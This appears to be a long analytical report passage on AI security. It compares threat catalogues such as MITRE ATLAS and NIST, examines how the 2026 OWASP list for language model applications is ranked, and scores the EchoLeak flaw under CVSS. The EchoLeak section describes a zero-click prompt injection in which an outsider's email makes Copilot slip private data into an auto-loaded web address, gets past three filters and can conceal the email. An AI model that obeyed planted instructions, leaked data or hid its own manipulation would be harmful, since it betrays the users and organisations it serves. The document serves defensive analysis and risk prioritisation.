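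The automated part has problems too. For a flaw in MLflow, a program for managing models, GPT-4o gave "IMP-T1645 exists in ATLAS" as part of its reason for choosing a category. ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML" (prompt injection is AML.T0051), so the model seems to have confirmed an entry that doesn't exist. The paper also describes this flaw in three incompatible ways: as a clash between two models' names, as a method of smuggling web requests, and as an attack that swaps words for synonyms to get past a filter.

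The paper does report one measure of agreement between people, a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people agreed on 95% of their labels, and chance alone would produce 30% agreement, kappa would be 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.93. A kappa of 0.93 is very high, but it applies to other labels, which record the stage of development at which a flaw appears and the parts of the system it affects. Two security professionals "double-checked" these labels, and if both were looking at the same proposed answers, they would have agreed more often than if each had labelled from scratch.

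The team also compared the program's labels with human labels for 200 flaws, sorted into eight classes. The program had a macro-F1 of 0.71, a score that balances wrong labels against missed ones and averages the result over the classes. The score rose to 0.87 when GPT-4o reviewed the uncertain cases. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the team also used these 200 flaws to adjust the program. If it did, 0.87 is too favourable.

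Neither number measures whether two people would agree that an incident matches an ATLAS technique, or that ATLAS lacks it. Liao and colleagues don't report a measure of agreement for LINDDUN either. Their experts reached a consensus, which doesn't show how closely they agreed at the start.

### Six attacks and two catalogues

Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their guide's attacks with both ATLAS and the adversarial machine learning taxonomy published by NIST, known as AI 100-2. NIST's 2025 edition draws on more than 400 references. It divides attacks by the type of AI, predictive or generative, and then by the attacker's objective, such as making a system unavailable or obtaining private data. Six of the guide's attacks were missing from at least one of the two:

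| Attack | What the attacker does | In NIST | In ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further to make it behave harmfully | No | No |
| Code injection | Hides code in a model file, to run when someone loads it | No | Yes |
| Attribute inference | Deduces an unknown fact about a person in the training data | Yes | No |
| Property inference | Deduces a general fact about the training data | Yes | No |
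| Prompt stealing | Works out a prompt from the output it produced | Yes | No |
| Rowhammer | Changes bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby ones | Yes | No |

A method from ecology gives a rough idea of how many attacks NIST and ATLAS might both miss. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The guide has 16 separate entries, if each variety of attack on training data counts as one. NIST has 14 of them, ATLAS has 11, and 10 are in both, which gives an estimated total of 14 × 11 ÷ 10, or 15.4. This is close to the guide's 16, but the method assumes the two samples are independent. People who compile catalogues read the same research, and Kiribuchi and colleagues relied heavily on NIST's report for their guide. An attack that nobody has published would be missing from all three, and the estimate would not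 account for it.

### Cisco's account of ATLAS's gaps

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) criticise ATLAS more broadly. They rate it on seven dimensions and give it a "Yes" only for AI security. It gets "Partial" for the AI life cycle and the supply chain, and "No" for harmful content, for systems with several agents or tools, for attacks that use images or sound, and for combining all these in one framework. They give Cisco's own framework a "Yes" on all seven.

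Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that result. Its researchers chose the dimensions and gave no rule for telling a "Partial" from a "Yes". The "No" for agents and tools is hard to reconcile with the agent techniques ATLAS had added three months earlier. The "No" for harmful content is fairer, since ATLAS describes what attackers do and a model can produce harmful content without an attacker.

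Cisco's catalogue has 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, but its published list has no entry for Rowhammer or property inference. It has an entry for hallucinations, but none for a person's inability to see or correct what a system has made up about them, which was the employee's problem in the holiday case. If Chang and colleagues had included people's control over their data as an eighth dimension, their framework would probably not have earned a "Yes" for it.

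### Where the gaps come from

Chang and colleagues object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. That is true, although its "feasible" label covers attacks that have worked only in research. Somebody still has to study those attacks and publish the results, so the catalogue depends partly on what interests researchers. Their coverage can be uneven. The privacy literature, for example, has many papers on leaks to users and few on agents. Waiting for evidence does, however, keep out speculative threats that would waste a defender's time.

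Delay is a separate problem, since a documented attack still has to reach the catalogue and then its users. These comparisons don't measure how long MITRE takes to add an attack, but they do show how quickly a copy goes out of date. Foundjem and colleagues used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques and cases up to 2024. By the time their paper came out in December 2025, MITRE had published a release with 66 techniques. A company that copied ATLAS into a spreadsheet in 2024 would have the same gap, which MITRE could not fix.

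Overlapping categories can make a catalogue look more complete than it is. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that model poisoning has three separate identifiers in NIST's taxonomy, because attackers can use it for different purposes and against different kinds of AI. A team that counts entries could therefore claim three successes for one defence against poisoning. Kiribuchi and colleagues also argue that "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attacks from two points of view. The guide avoids these overlaps by sorting attacks by technical method alone, but the attacker's purpose, which matters when estimating harm, then needs a separate column.

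Even with a fixed list, the number of gaps depends on who does the matching. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no ATLAS entry for prompt stealing. ATLAS does have an entry for extracting a model's system prompt, but they assigned it to prompt injection. Another analyst might reasonably have counted it for both. The same difficulty arose in the comparison of three methods, where it was unclear whether "evasion" included prompt injection. Two people should do such matching independently and report how often they agree before discussing the differences. This would take little effort and would distinguish real gaps from disagreements about wording.

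Harms that arise only when components combine are the hardest to catalogue. In the holiday case, a false sentence in a chat window does limited damage. If another agent reads it and books the flights, the employee loses money, although both agents are working much as their developers intended. Similarly, the three OpenClaw flaws allowed a takeover when combined. ATLAS had about 101 techniques in May 2026, which makes 5,050 pairs and nearly a million ordered sequences of three different techniques. Most of these are meaningless, but nobody could sort through them in advance for every kind of system. An analyst has to find the dangerous combinations from a diagram of the particular system, where most are impossible because the parts don't connect.

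### A vocabulary, a prompt or a measure

People who write threat catalogues can reply that they never meant them to be complete. Chang and colleagues note that NIST describes its terms as not exhaustive. They present their own framework as a "shared language and mental model" and advise against using it as a "static checklist". On this view, a missing entry is a nuisance, but people can still use the catalogue to discuss threats and add the entry later.

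The reply works well for LINDDUN, whose seven types were broad enough to describe everything the chatbot and the assistant produced. But a shared language needs terms that keep their meaning, and Cisco's report uses the same numbers for different things in its main text and its appendix. Technique 1.3 is prompt injection across several agents in the main text but goal manipulation in the appendix, and objective 2 changes from data theft to jailbreaking. A tester who received only the numbers could test for the wrong attack.

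Catalogues probably also prompt useful thought, though the evidence for this is thinner. Without the fabrication entry, many analysts wouldn't ask the good question about false personal data. However, none of these studies tested whether a catalogue helps people think of threats that aren't in it. It might hinder them if they stop looking at the end of the list.

The reply fails when someone uses a catalogue to measure security. Chang and colleagues do this when they offer "clear coverage indicators" and call their framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". A supplier who reports covering 90% of a catalogue tells the buyer nothing about threats outside it, and little about those inside it unless the supplier also states which release was used and who did the matching.

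Whenever Liao and colleagues found a threat that LINDDUN didn't describe well, they set it aside for discussion instead of forcing it into the nearest category. The nine new characteristics came out of those discussions. Any team could keep a list of such threats for its own system, so that its next analyst would know where the published catalogue had fallen short.

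## Ranking the risks: the 2026 OWASP list for language model applications

A team with a long list of threats has to decide which to deal with first. Many teams turn to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its lists of ten leading risks have no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline.

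OWASP's best-known list covers web applications and draws on data from more than 2.8 million of them. The list for language model applications started in 2023 without comparable data. Practitioners' votes on which risks mattered most were the sole basis for the order in the 2023 and 2025 editions. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at the time of the first list. The third edition, published at the start of August 2026, is the first to take account of recorded incidents.

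### Ten risks and their moves

The definitions below condense those given by Respan, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log or a tool call |
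| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or software package is compromised or differs from its description |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that trains, adjusts or feeds the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service, runs up the bill or lets someone copy the model |
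| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but credible output influences a person, a program or an agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Someone extracts instructions, tool descriptions or policies that the model receives out of the user's sight |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search that finds documents by similarity of meaning expose or corrupt what the model retrieves |
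| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Three risks climbed, and improper output handling fell a long way. The other six kept their order relative to each other, so supply chain, poisoning, hidden context and embedding weaknesses each dropped one place only because other risks moved. The lower rank of improper output handling doesn't mean that it has become safer. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created one of OWASP's tools, told ReversingLabs that it dropped because the risks above it had become more urgent.

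Unbounded consumption rose furthest in the ranking. An attacker can now trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost, because one request to an agent may set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, so OWASP also recommends spending caps.

Excessive agency rose three places because, according to OWASP, the damage now happens through agents. Respan illustrates the three causes of excessive agency: an extension that only needs to read a mailbox can also send from it, a connection meant for reading a database uses an account that can delete records, or a high-impact action goes ahead without anyone's confirmation. The accounts clerk's assistant had the third fault, since it could attach invoices to a reply without approval.

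*The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Wilson's remedies: read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other software, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company.

In an interview with ReversingLabs, Lumenize founder Larry Maccherone objected to the high ranking, arguing that an AI system with less agency will be less able to find and close its own security gaps. This is a fair warning against cutting agency across the board, but OWASP's category concerns agency beyond what the task needs. An agent that repairs its own code needs permission to change that code but not to email the firm's customers.

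The results of the comparison of three threat modelling methods also look worse under the new order. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the 2025 edition, which ranked excessive agency sixth. Of the top four risks in the 2026 ranking, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the first two and missed the third and fourth.

OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so a code's meaning can change between editions. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption, so anyone who sees only the code in an old audit report could look up the wrong risk. OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026).

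### How incidents entered the ranking

OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. Classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, sorted 6,639 of them. The other 1,075, about 14%, had too little detail to classify and were dropped. In the final ranking, the vote counted for three quarters and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to reflect a consensus, and one noisy year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

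Neither ReversingLabs nor Respan names the databases. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, has 7,725 entries, which is very close to OWASP's total. That similarity does not establish a connection, and the dataset's documentation mentions only the 2025 edition of the list.

The dataset is still a useful example of how people assemble such records. Its sources include the AI Incident Database, the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, security companies' blogs and a search of vulnerability databases with 56 keywords. It counts research demonstrations and red-team findings as incidents along with real attacks. It also has an entry for each probe in the scanner Garak, although a probe is just a test that anyone can run. OWASP (2025) also mixed documented exploits with research in its round-up of incidents. If the 7,714 records are a similar mix, a published demonstration may count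 as much as a theft.

An incident count also doesn't measure severity. An invented software flaw that wastes an engineer's afternoon counts the same as a fraud that empties a company's account. Practitioners can consider both frequency and harm when they vote, so the two halves of the ranking measure slightly different things.

A risk's rank by incidents also depends partly on how much OWASP includes under its name, since a broad category collects more incidents than a narrow one. Unbounded consumption has included model theft since 2025, which the 2023 edition listed separately. In 2026 OWASP put instructions hidden in images or sound under prompt injection, and insecure code from coding assistants under improper output handling. It reasoned that adding small categories would have fragmented the list, which is sensible for a list people have to remember.

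### Does the arithmetic put prompt injection first?

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote. It would have fallen out of the top ten if OWASP had used incidents alone, so OWASP must have ranked at least eleven candidates. For sensitive information disclosure, the vote was consistent with the incident record.

ReversingLabs, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all give the weights, but none of them explains what OWASP multiplied by them. It could have used ranks, vote totals or scores on a common scale. With ranks, the simplest formula would be

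score = ¾ × rank by vote + ¼ × rank by incidents

where the lowest score comes first. The ranks below are assumptions that fit the published descriptions, except for prompt injection's first place in the vote, which OWASP reported.

| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by incidents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
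| Misinformation | 10 | 1 | 7.75 |

If the ranks were simply averaged, prompt injection would come third. Its true score could only be worse, because eleventh is the best rank by incidents it could have had. Only a formula that gave the vote more than 90% of the weight would place it above a risk that was second on both measures. Misinformation's score is about right for the seventh place it received. Simple averaging therefore fits one of the two big disagreements but not the other.

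Averaging scores could keep prompt injection first, because scores, unlike ranks, preserve the size of a lead. Suppose each risk gets up to 100 points for votes, weighted at 75%, and up to 100 for incidents, weighted at 25%. With 100 for votes and 5 for incidents, prompt injection would score 76.25. Disclosure, with 80 and 60, would score 75. If disclosure had 70 for incidents, it would score 77.5 and rank first. With these weights, prompt injection stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents.

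The published accounts conflict over which of these happened. ReversingLabs, which interviewed Wilson, says the balance between votes and incidents determines every final rank. If so, OWASP almost certainly combined scores. Invicti says prompt injection ranks first mainly because OWASP believes strong defences keep its incident count low. That would make its top ranking a matter of judgement, and if OWASP did average ranks, somebody must have moved prompt injection back to the top afterwards.

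Combined scores seem more likely, because Invicti may have merged the reason for the low count with the reason for the rank. Each candidate's vote total and incident count would settle the question. A company could also use them to apply its own weights, which could change the result. With equal weights in the example above, disclosure would beat prompt injection by 70 to 52.5. So even if prompt injection ranked first on its combined score, that score depended on a weight that OWASP's leaders chose.

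### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP's explanation is the "defense effect", meaning that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is probably partly true. Models have become much more resistant, as the results for Claude Opus 5 showed, and many companies now limit what a manipulated model can do.

But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good defences have kept recorded incidents low. That explanation also has to account for why sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the record, even though companies have spent heavily for decades on preventing leaks.

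Using the defence effect to justify the ranking has another weakness, because it means no number of recorded injections could move prompt injection down the list. A high number would be read as evidence that the risk is serious, and a low number as evidence that teams are working hard against a serious risk. Invicti's claim that low counts mean the defences are working goes further than the evidence.

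Another possibility is that successful injections seldom get into vulnerability databases, which record flaws in products, usually ones that a supplier can fix. An attacker who tricks one company's own email assistant has not revealed a flaw in a particular version of a product, and the company has little reason to disclose the attack. The company might not even know about it, since the only trace could be an ordinary-looking reply among thousands.

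OpenClaw's security advisories support this explanation. Very few of them concerned the text that the model reads. A likely reason is that the project's reporting rules exclude injections that don't also get past another boundary. Strong defences can't be the reason, because researchers had shown that injections worked.

New reporting laws may widen this gap. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability. Constantin points out that the law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. A firm that gave its own assistant too many permissions may therefore have nothing to report.

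The count could also be low because people file incidents by their consequences. If an injected email makes the assistant send out invoices, the headline will be about the leaked invoices. In a case that didn't involve injection, researchers found hundreds of badly configured servers and databases, and the OECD entry's title, *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), puts the exposed data first. A classifier that reads such a title would probably label the incident as disclosure, however the attacker got in.

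OWASP's diagram of the ten risks makes this confusion easy to see. Eric describes three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle, and impacts at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three. Prompt injection is a way in, excessive agency is mainly an amplifier, and disclosure is presumably an impact. If each incident gets only one label, only one stage of the attack counts towards the ranking. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* avoids this by allowing several OWASP categories for each incident. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether OWASP's classifiers also allowed several.

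Of these explanations, missing reports and filing by consequence seem more convincing than strong defences, because each follows from how the records come about and OpenClaw provides a direct example of the first. All three could be true at once, though, and different data would test each of them:

- **Filing by consequence:** Two people could take a random sample of the 6,639 incidents and separately record how each attack began and what harm it did. If many disclosure and agency incidents began with injected text, the labels are hiding injections.
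- **Missing reports:** Incident-response firms and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, could publish the share of their cases that involved injection. A much higher share than in the public databases would show that the databases leave injections out.
- **Strong defences:** Companies could publish attempted and successful injections for similar systems with different levels of protection. OWASP's explanation predicts many attempts everywhere, but few successes where protection is strong. If weakly protected systems also had few successes, something else would have to explain the low count.

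The low count is a poor reason for a defence plan to ignore prompt injection, whichever explanation is right. The correct explanation matters more for deciding where to spend money. If injections were recorded as leaks and harmful actions, tighter permissions would prevent many incidents now attributed to other risks.

### Why misinformation ranks higher in the record than in the vote

Misinformation, by contrast, did poorly in the vote but ranked near the top on incidents. Respan notes that this is the widest gap of any risk. Misinformation rose two places from the 2025 edition.

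According to OWASP, the record shows that wrong answers lead to wrong actions more often than voters assumed. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. A false answer in a chat window used to harm only a reader who believed it, but a model's output may now start a tool call or go to another agent. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. The false promise of leave to an employee was a similar case.

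The voters' background may also have affected the result, since most of them attack and defend systems, and misinformation can occur without an attacker. The same focus on attackers left false output off the threat lists in the comparison of three methods, so the vote probably does understate this risk.

However, the incident record may overstate misinformation. Vulnerability databases rarely include false answers because there is usually no flaw to patch, so most of these incidents presumably came from the AI-harm database. Misinformation's rank would then depend heavily on how many of the 7,714 records came from that database. If OWASP had added another large vulnerability database, misinformation might have dropped several places in the incident ranking even if models misled people just as often.

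The misinformation category may also include deliberate deception, although the entry is meant for applications that produce wrong answers. MIT hosts an analysis of the AI Incident Database in which a language model classified the entries and tagged about half of them as intentionally caused. If OWASP's harm database has a similar mixture, it will contain deepfakes and other deliberate deceptions. A classifier with no separate category for these might file them under misinformation. Checking a few hundred records would show how often this happened.

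These doubts don't justify putting misinformation back in ninth place. Companies can check the risk in their own systems by sampling outputs and counting the errors that someone acted on. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's main controls are basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before anyone or anything acts on them.

### A separate list for agents

OWASP published another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the list covers goal hijacking (redirecting an agent to an attacker's purpose), tool misuse, abuse of privileges, memory poisoning and rogue agents.

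The August 2026 edition of the older list defines the boundary between it and the agent list for the first time. The older list applies while a model is a component inside an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects in other systems, OWASP treats it as an actor, and the agent list applies. OWASP concedes that neither list is complete on its own, and Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary.

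*OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) assigns the older list to the "model layer" and the agent list to the "execution layer", while CyberSaint contrasts model behaviour with autonomous behaviour. Both divide the lists more neatly than OWASP does, but excessive agency fits neither description because it is third on the older list and yet concerns what a system may do. OWASP handles the overlap by cross-referencing the agent list in its entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption.

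A single attack on the mailbox assistant can fall under both lists. A stranger's email changes the model's behaviour, which is prompt injection on the older list. The model then sends out invoices, which is tool misuse on the agent list. If the email also plants a note that takes effect next month, that is memory poisoning on the agent list, though the older list's prompt injection entry now also covers injections that persist in memory. A company that counts incidents under both lists could count this one email three times.

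A team can avoid most of this confusion by starting from its system diagram. If any arrow leads from the model to a tool, a lasting memory or another agent, the team needs both lists, even if nobody in the company calls the product an agent.

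## Scoring one flaw: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

OWASP's list ranks broad kinds of risk, but a security team also has to decide which individual flaw to fix first. For ordinary software, it usually starts from a severity score. EchoLeak is a test of how well this works for generative AI. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same attack 7.5.

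### How the flaw worked and who was harmed

Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The group's own account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model then follows the email's instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's app loads that address automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

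Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which sites the page could load content from. Aim Labs got past all three. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails, files or Teams messages Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

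Nobody is known to have lost data. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said no attacker had exploited the flaw, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The evidence is largely Microsoft's word, because the attacker's email could also tell Copilot not to mention the email, leaving the victim little to notice. But the demonstrated attack sent the data out through one of Microsoft's own services, so Microsoft was presumably well placed to check.

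Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". Willison (2025), in a blog post, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison's description seems more accurate, since the older attacks also hid stolen data in a link. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to malicious content or could steal only very limited data, and EchoLeak had neither restriction.

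### An identifier, a type and a score

Security teams keep track of flaws in ordinary software with three kinds of record:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly recorded flaw an identifier. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711, just as OpenClaw's one-click takeover is CVE-2026-25253. The number has no bearing on how serious the flaw is.
- **CWE** (Common Weakness Enumeration) classifies the underlying mistake, such as a missing permission check.
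- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US-based non-profit, owns and maintains it.

EchoLeak's weakness type has changed since publication. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the change log, lists the original type as CWE-77 (command injection). GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces the official records, now lists CWE-74, the broader family of injection flaws. That family also includes SQL injection, so a team that searches by type will find EchoLeak among thousands of flaws that need a different fix.

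Ravia argues for narrower categories and compares the problem with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, one area of memory, they could build a defence specific to them. Ravia proposes "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term helps defenders by describing what to look for, which is an outsider's email that refers to information beyond the email itself.

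### Working out the 9.3

Microsoft published its ratings as a vector, a string of abbreviations from which anyone can calculate the score. In EchoLeak's vector, for example, "AC:L" stands for low attack complexity. The table below spells out all eight ratings behind the base score. CVSS version 3.1 assigns a weight to each rating except scope, which determines which formula is used.

| Metric | Microsoft's rating | Weight |
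|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low: no special conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed: harm extends beyond the flawed component | – |
| Confidentiality (C) | High loss | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low loss | 0.22 |
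| Availability (A) | No loss | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the formulas. The first four weights give the exploitability score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three kinds of loss are combined so that each further loss adds less than it would alone:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

For a changed scope, the impact score is

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

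The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 because the scope changed:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29

CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, which makes 9.3. Scores from 9.0 are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high".

### How the US database arrived at 7.5

Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was, but they rated the scope as unchanged and found no loss of integrity. Their impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. The scope rating accounts for 1.1 points of the difference from Microsoft's score, and the integrity rating for 0.7.

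The public records contain the ratings but not the reasoning, though both choices of scope are defensible. The harm crossed from one component to another if Copilot and the mailbox count as separate components, but not if Microsoft 365 is a single system. Microsoft's "low" rating for integrity seems right, because the attacker controlled part of Copilot's answer but altered no files. Ravia writes of a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, which would raise Microsoft's score to 10.0, but the attack Ravia describes steals data rather than changing it.

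Microsoft and NIST agreed on a rating of "none" for user interaction, but this is also questionable because the attack couldn't begin until an employee asked Copilot a question. CVSS version 3.1 allows only "none" or "required", and "required" would lower Microsoft's score from critical to high, at 8.2. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists a third option in version 4.0, "passive", which suits a victim who is doing normal work.

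Other ratings of Copilot flaws vary too. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, first rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial", then rated it "total" three days later. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), a Copilot flaw from October 2025 received the same vector as EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a later flaw with the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak but a score of 7.1, with user interaction required and scope unchanged. The two flaws may differ in ways that the description doesn't show.

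These examples show that scores can differ, but not how often they do. Measuring that would take a study in which many trained people independently scored the same AI flaws. Until then, a company with a rule such as "fix critical flaws within a week" should decide in advance whose score triggers it.

### What the score leaves out

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines the base score as constant over time and based on a reasonable worst case. Both assumptions fit a coding error in a particular version of a program much better than they fit an AI assistant.

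Attacks on AI systems are hard to score partly because they often succeed only some of the time, as the chatbot tests showed. EchoLeak also depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email. Aim Labs made this more likely by covering many workplace topics in one long message, but Ravia gives no success rate. CVSS can reflect this uncertainty only by changing attack complexity from low to high, which would lower Microsoft's score to 7.5. An attack that works one time in three could therefore get the same score as one that works one time in a thousand.

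The harm also depends on what the assistant can reach. Willison identifies a dangerous combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and removing any one would have prevented the theft. CVSS can account for this through the environmental metrics described in FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, which let an organisation adjust the score to its own circumstances. If a firm's Copilot could read only documents the firm had already published, the confidentiality loss would be "none" and Microsoft's 9.3 would fall to 5.8. But each customer would have to make that adjustment itself, and few have a reason to when there is no patch to schedule.

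Connecting a payment tool to the agent increases the risk, because an attacker can then use the same injected email to commit fraud. A base score published before the firm connects the tool won't change to reflect this.

Model updates cause another problem. A CVE record for ordinary software lists the affected versions, so a user can check whether an installation is safe. GCVE's entry for EchoLeak has only a dash in the version field, because Microsoft runs Copilot as a service and changes it without customers' involvement. An injection that worked on the old model might fail on a new one, and one that failed before might now work. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, object to static scores because retraining and changing data can erode a safeguard after the assessment. This is one more reason to repeat the original attack after every update, as Reddy and Gujral recommend.

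A CVSS score also falls only slightly once a flaw is fixed. The temporal metrics adjust the base score for how mature the attack is and whether a fix exists. For EchoLeak's vector, they reduce 9.3 to 8.1. Microsoft's fix covered every customer at once, whereas such a small reduction makes sense when thousands of customers still have to install a patch. The vector also rates exploit code as "unproven", although Aim Labs had a working demonstration.

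### When a model's behaviour is a vulnerability

A behaviour generally qualifies for a CVE number when someone can use it to break a product's security by reading, changing or blocking something they shouldn't be able to. Copilot has such a vulnerability if a stranger's email can make it reveal last year's sales to the stranger, but not if it merely misstates those sales. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, notes that CVE databases don't record how often models hallucinate or show bias. A firm that plans only from CVE records will therefore miss some of its most frequent losses.

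Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* similarly accepts CVSS for many AI security findings but not for AI safety. This distinction is harder to apply when a user gets a chatbot to break its rules. The same technique might make the chatbot swear at the user who asked it to, which exposes nothing, or reveal another customer's order. The outcome is therefore a better test of whether a finding is a security issue than the technique, and it depends on the product around the model.

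EchoLeak's CVE number is therefore assigned to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia reports that Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, but neither the model nor its tendency to follow instructions in an email appears in the CVE record. Another company could have built an assistant with the same weakness on the same model, and it would not have learned of the weakness by searching for CVE-2025-32711.

Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's CVE number itself, as software suppliers often do for their own products. It published a record even though customers could do nothing about the flaw, which is marked there as affecting an "exclusively hosted service". Another supplier could fix such a flaw without publishing a record, so a product with no CVE numbers isn't necessarily safer than Copilot.

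### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to account for what an agent can do. According to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, and the security company Spektion still gave that as the current version in mid-2026. OWASP starts from a CVSS score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

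uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total is the sum of the scores for ten characteristics of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if protection is absent or ineffective, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

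AIVSS accepts only CVSS version 4.0 as input. EchoLeak has no published version 4.0 score, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish government's record, lists it as "pending analysis". If we assume that the only harm is a high loss of confidentiality in Copilot, EchoLeak would score 8.7 under version 4.0 with no user interaction and 7.1 with passive interaction.

The ten factors also require judgement. These are two plausible readings of OWASP's scoring guide, both for Copilot as it was before the fix:

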